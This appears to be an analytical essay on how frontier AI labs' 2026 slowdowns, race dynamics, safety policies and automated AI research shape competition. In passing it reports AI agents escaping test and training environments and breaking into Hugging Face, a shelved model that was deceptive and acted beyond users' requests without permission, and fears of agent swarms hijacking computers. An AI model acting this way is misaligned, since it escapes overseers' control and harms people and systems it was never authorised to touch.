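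Some studies list companies separately. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) finds Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the most important measures. OpenAI made 19 of the 95 notable models of 2025. These figures measure how much each company produced, but not what outsiders would have done without it.

A study of one lab's influence would need a sudden change at that lab alone, and two groups of researchers who differed in how much they relied on it. Meta's decision to keep its flagship model closed in April 2026 is a candidate. One could compare academics who had been building on Llama with similar academics who had been building on Alibaba's Qwen. If research on how models work internally fell from 30% to 22% of the first group's papers and from 30% to 27% of the second group's, the estimated effect of Meta's decision would be

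(22 − 30) − (27 − 30) = −5 percentage points

The second group's change serves as an estimate of what would have happened anyway. This estimate is reasonable only if the two groups had followed similar trends for some years beforehand and nothing else affected just one of them. The study would also need records of which models each group used, and a few years of later papers. Meta changed its policy less than a year ago and largely reversed the change after six months.

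Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who collaborate with companies or move to them, to see whether their topics change. Doing this for each lab separately would help, but people probably choose a lab because they already like its topics. A forced change is more informative. For example, Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because of a US government licence rule, and neither Anthropic nor the researchers had chosen the timing.

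This kind of comparison would still miss the largest effects. If one lab changes what almost everyone works on, as OpenAI arguably did with GPT-3, both groups change together and the difference between them doesn't show the effect. Estimating it requires working out who would have done the same thing next, and when.

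## How rivals respond when one lab speeds up or holds back

When one lab slows down, its rivals may feel less pressure and slow down too, or they may use the chance to overtake it. Their response could double the effect of the lab's decision or cancel much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, which provides a little evidence about how rivals react.

### Two labs that react to each other

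Suppose that labs A and B each change their effort by *r* times any change in the other's, and that A cuts its effort by one unit for reasons of its own. If *r* is 0.5, B responds with a cut of 0.5, A responds to that with a further 0.25, B with 0.125, and so on. The cuts add up to

A's change = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²)

B's change = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*²)

total change = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, B eases off when A does. A ends up 1.33 units lower and B 0.67 lower, so the total falls by 2, and the labs' reactions double the effect of A's original decision. If *r* is −0.5, B tries harder when A eases off. A still ends up 1.33 lower, but B ends up 0.67 higher, so the total falls by only 0.67.

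The same arithmetic applies when a lab speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, one extra unit of effort from A adds two units to the total. So a lab that expects rivals to follow when it slows down should also expect them to follow when it speeds up.

With more than two labs, the total change is still the initial change times 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) if each lab responds by *r* times the average change among the others, but each lab is a smaller part of the field. If a lab with a fifth of the field's effort initially cuts its own by 10%, the field's effort falls by 2% if nobody reacts, by 4% if *r* is 0.5, and by 1.3% if *r* is −0.5.

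Real labs probably don't have a single *r*. They may copy a rival's safety practices but not its pace, and they may speed up when a rival does without slowing down when it does. Some reactions also take longer than others. A chief executive can endorse a rival's essay within hours, but changing a training plan takes weeks or months.

### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race, which explains why labs might match each other's speed at the expense of safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. In a simple version, each team has a random capability between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

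Each team also has a level of enmity towards its rivals, ranging from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team can see how capable the others are. The leader would like to be perfectly careful, but the runner-up could then cut corners and win. The runner-up won't do this if it would have to take so much risk that it would rather let the leader win. The most careful the leader can be without inviting an overtaking attempt is

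safety level = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

In this model, adding teams makes disaster more likely because it tends to narrow the gap between the top two. When enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A team far behind the top two has no effect, because only the gap between those two matters.

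As an exception, a third team can make the outcome slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it has more room to be careful, and no team minds losing very much.

Information can make the race more dangerous too. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about either team's capability, the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. Neither team knows that the race is close, so each has less reason to take extra risks.

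This model of a single race with one prize leaves a lot out. Real labs release a new AI system every few months, and their customers can leave if a system is unreliable. In the model, safety only puts a team at a disadvantage, so no team can benefit from a reputation for it.

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on safety being an advantage. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that a careful lab publishes, and they may match its practices to compete for staff and customers. Its published analyses of risk also help outsiders oversee the whole industry. Amodei calls the result a "race to the top", which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

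In the two-lab model, Amodei claims that *r* is positive for safety practice. He also admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which means *r* is positive for capabilities too. He accepts this acceleration because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, though he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent when the company isn't in the lead.

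Zvi Mowshowitz uses that footnote to argue that if a lab can raise standards from second place, it has less excuse for speeding everyone up by being first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both, one to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and one to better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gain in safety doesn't make up for the acceleration.

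Mowshowitz also has a smaller doubt about Amodei's habit of asking new hires to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. New hires who want to fit in have a reason to name a practice Anthropic is proud of, even if it wasn't why they joined. He still thinks the habit usually has a good effect.

The disagreement depends on how much more a lab influences safety, and how much more it speeds up its rivals, when it is first instead of a close second. Nobody has measured either difference, and both may be small because the leading labs are only weeks apart.

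### Whether one lab's pause would spread

Anthropic considered pausing alone in June 2026 and decided that it would achieve little. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they want. For a meaningful pause, several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

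Amodei admits that Anthropic speeds up its rivals by leading, so one would expect them to slow down at least a little if it stopped. The claim that they wouldn't is compatible with his admission only if rivals respond more strongly to a leader's progress than to its stopping. That's possible, because a lab just behind a leader that stops can take first place without changing its pace.

Even then, if the second-placed lab carried on at its own speed, the pause would delay the best available model by at least the leader's usual lead of about seven weeks. It is fair to call that "much less" than the delay from a coordinated pause.

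A comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives a numerical argument against one lab stopping alone. If things go well 80% of the time when a careful lab builds powerful AI quickly and 60% of the time when its rivals do, the careful lab would lower the odds by 20 percentage points by stopping. This assumes that the rivals wouldn't change their behaviour. If the pause made them careful enough to raise their 60% above 80%, stopping would be the better choice.

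Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to a standard problem in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Checking on each other isn't enough to solve this, because both labs would still want to break any agreement. Someone also has to punish them if they do.

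Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. If the other labs have the same preference, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down as long as it can see the others doing so. Good verification would then solve most of the problem. But Favaro and Clark say that the incentive to cheat is "enormous", because a lab that secretly continues could inherit the lead. A lab that would cheat if it could is in a prisoner's dilemma instead. Favaro and Clark also say that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

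### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

The leading labs' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop training if a model crossed a danger threshold and the company couldn't be certain it would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

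Under the replacement, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. The top labs are usually close enough that a delay could erase the lead within a couple of months, ending the obligation no matter how dangerous the model still was.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser, leaving open whether the company will follow its own protocols if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

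These clauses are sensible because withholding a dangerous capability protects people less if it is already available elsewhere. But they also let the least careful lab influence the others' rules. Under Anthropic's policy, a rival that catches up by skipping safety work can end Anthropic's duty to wait. OpenAI's conditions make such a chain reaction less likely because the company would have to publicly justify changing its rules.

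### What the labs said in 2026

Staff at the labs were the first to call for a slowdown together. On 28 July 2026 they published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories from the first day, 867 of them named. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

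The open letter from frontier lab employees, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they don't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

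Amodei went further on 12 September and called for the labs to slow the growth of capabilities now. His reasons, given in his first essay on pacing, were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

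*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and that Sam Altman agreed and promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. Musk's support was not disinterested, because Anthropic rents a lot of computing capacity from his company.

The best example of a race to the top in 2026 came when Anthropic committed to a specific practice and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI, its closest rival, would follow. Anthropic has since started working with evaluators embedded in the company. The White House also recommended similar steps in an accord with the industry, so if the practice becomes normal, Anthropic's example won't be the only reason.

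On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they want to keep competition but restrain it.

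Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs were keeping to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would help labs verify a slowdown. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, it could also encourage risk-taking by showing the labs how close the race is, which is a reason to have an agreement in place before asking every lab to publish its scores.

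### What the labs did

Far fewer actions than statements slowed anything down, and the US government was behind some of them.

| When in 2026 | What slowed down | Who decided | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Several weeks |
| June | Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | US government | Unclear |
| July | Training at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Unclear |
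| September | Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | Unclear |
| October | Release of OpenAI's next Astra model | OpenAI | About two to seven weeks |
| November | Anthropic's next pre-training run | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

OpenAI had the most obvious reasons to hold back. After the Hugging Face incident, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for the company's research systems and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. On 1 September, OpenAI rated its newest model, Astra, "critical" for hacking, the first time it had given a model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

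That month an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. The model had also become more persistent, which is useful in long tasks but can lead it to keep trying to do something it has no permission to do.

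Shelving a finished model is more convincing than signing a letter, because it costs money. Still, the timing gave OpenAI other reasons to look careful. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, so customers got a different model and waited only a few extra weeks for their next upgrade. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

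Google showed no sign of slowing its releases. By Artificial Analysis' count, it released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. A lab can't train and test a new frontier model in a few weeks, so Google must have been working on most of these models before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. If Google took advantage of OpenAI's restraint, it did so at most by choosing not to delay them.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities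 teams to alignment and related projects.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that each time a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. The wait slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, would like the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

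### How much time a delay buys

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable description of the commercial risk, but the effect on the technology is probably much smaller.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results as median estimates with wide uncertainty.

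| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week postponement of pre-training delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Meanwhile, the lab's researchers can still run small experiments and improve existing models with reinforcement learning, and the big run can use anything they learn before it starts.

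The waiting period has a larger effect because it repeats with every new model. But the estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the waiting continues throughout the period of rapid progress. If only Anthropic waits and a rival is ten days behind, the rival catches up after ten days and the frontier advances without Anthropic.

Moving the staff to alignment work may matter more than either measure, at least for safety. People who stay at Anthropic don't take their knowledge to a competitor. If they develop alignment techniques that other labs adopt, the benefit also lasts after rivals catch up.

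Outsiders can't easily tell how real the postponement is. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training some models and was due to spend the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Anthropic hasn't published a training schedule that would settle this. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could give a better answer, because they have access to the company's training processes.

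### What so short a record can show

OpenAI held back in September 2026, and Anthropic did so in November. This is weak evidence that one lab's restraint leads others to hold back, because both companies were responding to the same events. The Hugging Face incident alarmed the whole industry, similar but less severe incidents happened at other labs, and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned with a warning about the danger.

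In the two-lab model, suppose an alarming event would make each lab cut its effort by one unit if it ignored the other lab. Once the labs react to each other, each cuts by 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) units, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 1 when *r* is 0, and about 0.67 when *r* is −0.5. The two cuts are equal whatever the value of *r*, so an observer can't infer *r* just from seeing the labs slow down together.

A better test needs something that slows down only one lab. The government's licence rule of June 2026 did not provide one, because the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month, leaving no unaffected rival for comparison.

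The evidence is clearer on safety practice, where a lab can react quickly. Altman's promise about evaluators came within hours of Amodei's proposal and referred to it directly, so it is less likely that something else prompted both. But a promise is easy to make, and evaluators burden a lab much less than slowing down would.

Outsiders won't know whether Anthropic's delay changed anyone's training plans until at least the middle of 2027. If Google or OpenAI postpones a large run without an incident of its own, or adopts a waiting period, that would suggest a positive *r* for speed. If they bring their runs forward, that would suggest a negative one. If they carry on as planned, outsiders probably won't be able to tell whether they reacted slightly or not at all.

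### Government orders and competition law

A government can slow down several labs at once, which no lab can do alone. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI eventually split the release into restricted tiers. Nolan reports that officials had found capabilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

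These orders affected who could use the models more than how fast the labs developed new ones. A lab that can't sell a model can still use it for research. The administration had also published few rules, so a lab couldn't know in advance which capabilities would lead to restrictions.

Labs that agree among themselves to delay new models risk violating American competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. But a lab can lawfully slow down on its own, and its rivals can independently decide to follow its public example.

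*Coordinated Pausing* proposes an agreement under which a lab that finds a dangerous capability in one of its models pauses the relevant work and notifies the other labs, which then pause similar work. They all resume only after they have analysed the capability and put adequate precautions in place. The agreement could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Competition law is one of the main obstacles to the voluntary versions. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed with the principle that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

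Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination need government support. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, since a lab can hire evaluators or shelve a model without anyone's permission.

### Objections to letting the labs set the pace

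David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the labs are free to slow down now if they believe their own warnings. He is right that they can, as the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show. But the warnings may still be sincere, because in an assurance game a lab can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. The objection is still a fair reason for the labs to take the steps that require little sacrifice, and to say what they would give up if others joined them.

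A lab could decide by itself to postpone going public. OpenAI said it would hold off on a stock-market listing in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its plans for one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) takes this as a sign that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions.

Karpf mainly objects to companies deciding how to restrain themselves. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February, which supports his second point.

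Karpf is also sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. If the evaluators earn far less than Anthropic's staff, Karpf expects many of them to apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, somebody with a stake in the company will probably be paying them.

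In his second essay, Amodei proposes a law that would require evaluators at every frontier lab and let the government block dangerous models. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause. This goes beyond self-regulation, though Anthropic would already comply with much of the law when it took effect.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its design. Suppose one lab has 100 units of computing power, another has 50, and a law lets each double its computing power every year. After a year they have 200 and 100, so the smaller lab can never catch up. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would instead hold up the leader while the others kept going.

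Compulsory testing and evaluators add a fixed cost, which is a bigger burden for a small lab than for a large one. Open-weight developers would also have trouble with any rule that lets a regulator withdraw a dangerous model, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model shouldn't use it for frontier research, while everybody else should have access to it. He opposes slowing AI down, but thinks that labs which say they want to should accept this rule. The frontier could still advance under the rule, although Howard claims that by definition it wouldn't. The leader could make progress with its older models, and a rival could use the best model to overtake it. The rule would do more to keep the labs close together than to stop them, and closer races are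 more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

### The limit set by China

American labs can't slow down indefinitely without losing their lead if Chinese labs keep going. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, and the average measured gap was about seven months. If Chinese labs keep their current pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months with American labs working at half speed, or 35 months with them working at 80% of normal speed. In both cases, American labs would be seven months behind where they would otherwise have been when the lead ran out, because the size of the lead sets the total delay and the labs can choose only how to spread it out.

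The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have less to copy. Export controls and better protection against distillation could raise it further. Amodei therefore thinks that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

Lifland agrees that a slowdown would help but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

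Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint rules for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. By the end of November 2026, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

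## Whether automated AI research will widen the leader's advantage

A seven-week lead gives a lab little advantage if research proceeds at its usual pace. The advantage would be much greater if the lab's own model did most of the research on the next one. The leader would then have a better automated researcher than its rivals as well as a better product, and might pull further ahead with every new model. The labs have started to automate their research, so one lab's decisions could soon matter more.

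### How a model helps to build its successor

A lab usually gives its best model to its own staff first. The model writes the code for experiments, runs them and suggests what to try next. The lab uses the changes that work in its next training run and gets a better model sooner than it would have with people alone. The staff then repeat the process with the new model. If AI did every step, this would be full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic said in June 2026 had not yet happened.

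In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and in that quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that counting lines of code overstates productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that the eightfold figure means each researcher's output has at least doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

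Claude is also good at experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

There is weaker evidence that models can choose what to try. Anthropic identified 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and had its models suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, this shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement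 than people.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that each lab report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), but that share depends heavily on what counts as leading. The division of computing power is less open to dispute, and it shows whether a lab is giving its AI researchers enough chips to be useful.

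### Where the loop can stall

AI speeds up some steps much more than others. Suppose a lab needs 16 weeks of preparation and eight weeks of training to produce a new model. If AI makes the preparation ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 24 weeks to 9.6, so the lab produces models 2.5 times as fast. Even instant preparation would only triple its speed, unless training also got shorter.

Human review can hold up the cycle in the same way. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has an automated reviewer, but in a retrospective test the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website.

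Experiments also need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work to double a lab's overall progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally supplies half, the methods have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model these are equally important, so

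pace of new methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, tripling the pace of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra suggests that it may currently take about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which is consistent with a tripled pace, but converting their speed-up into overall progress is very uncertain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double progress, while Anthropic's own estimate implied that it would take about a 40-fold speed-up.

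The square root also limits how much a better model can help the leader. Suppose lab A's model multiplies its research labour by nine and lab B's weaker model multiplies it by four. A progresses at twice the normal pace and B at 1.5 times. After six months, A has extended its lead by only three months of ordinary progress, despite having more than twice B's effective workforce. If B also had twice as much compute for experiments, it would move at 1.9 times the normal pace and nearly keep up.

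Even this may be too favourable to A, because it assumes that labour can partly replace chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic analysis suggested that labs can substitute labour for chips fairly easily. But when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found that labs need both. If so, extra AI researchers without extra chips would soon achieve very little.

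Returns may also diminish simply because AI agents can do only the easier parts of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. It clears those quickly, but people still have to pick the rest. If this comparison is right, a lab with a slightly more capable agent would get some results before its rivals do, but the rivals could get the same ones as soon as their own agents were capable enough.

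### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

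METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason for the difference is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and weaken the finding. Another, which would not weaken it, is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

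METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The AI Futures Project drew the same figure from METR's assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

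Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks can be ruled out, because extra labour could not have nearly doubled the pace of progress if chips had already been the limit. But chips could still become the limit later, and Davidson says that whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way".

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It did so to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about that, it knows things about automating research that its rivals don't, which is some evidence for a widening lead. But a company might also redact too much out of caution.

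### How soon AI could do the research alone

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

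Simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of their methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Less than three months earlier, even the group's fastest forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Either that model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and the group leans towards the first explanation.

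Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating, but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't keep accelerating. A slower timetable would give followers more time to catch up. If full automation didn't come until 2040, for example, a lab that fell behind in automating its research would have years to buy chips and hire people before its rival's AI could do research on its own.

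A short lead is worth more when research is moving faster. A seven-week lead equals 12 weeks of ordinary progress at 1.7 times the normal pace, and would equal 70 weeks at ten times.

### How an unchanged lag becomes a larger gap

METR's time horizons show the same effect. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks now double about every 3.6 months. They used to double about every seven. If two labs are on the same trend, one behind the other, then

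leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag | Ratio when horizons double every 7 months | Ratio when they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |

The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. The models of a lab six months behind would have a horizon of about 15 hours at the old rate of doubling, but only about 8.5 hours at the new rate. To keep the leader's horizon at 1.8 times its own, as it would have been at the old rate, the lab would have to cut its lag to about three months.

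The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the labs' compute and could no longer grow so quickly. By November growth hadn't slowed, and a doubling time of 3.6 months still meant about a tenfold increase a year. But this growth was measured mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other areas, which would include the judgement that research depends on.

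The feedback loop from automated research can make the leader's advantage in capability much larger without increasing the time the follower needs to catch up. Suppose two labs are identical except that one is six months ahead, and each lab's pace depends only on how good its own model is. The follower then reaches every stage six months after the leader. If both labs gain one point of capability a month, the gap is six points. When both have sped up to three points a month, the gap is 18 points, but the follower still needs six months to reach the leader's current level.

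The follower's lag behind the leader will grow only if automation gives the leader something the follower doesn't get when its own model reaches the same level, such as a larger share of the world's chips, or if the follower can no longer copy from the leader.

### Whether the leader will pull away

A lab could stop others from copying by reserving its best model for its own researchers' daily use. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before selected outsiders got access. METR's estimate for Anthropic also depends partly on internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a steady pace with one jump at Mythos could explain the public models alone, but that the internal models make this explanation hard to believe.

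Even a released model is more useful to the lab that made it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford claims that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The figure is loose, and a rival lab isn't an ordinary user, but a lab can certainly run far more copies of its own model than most customers could afford.

Holding a model back for long is expensive, though, because Anthropic needs customers to cover its computing bills. If it sold only old models while OpenAI and Google sold new ones, it would soon lose some of the revenue that pays for its research. It seems able to afford keeping a model to itself for a few months, but not for a few years unless the model earns money in some other way.

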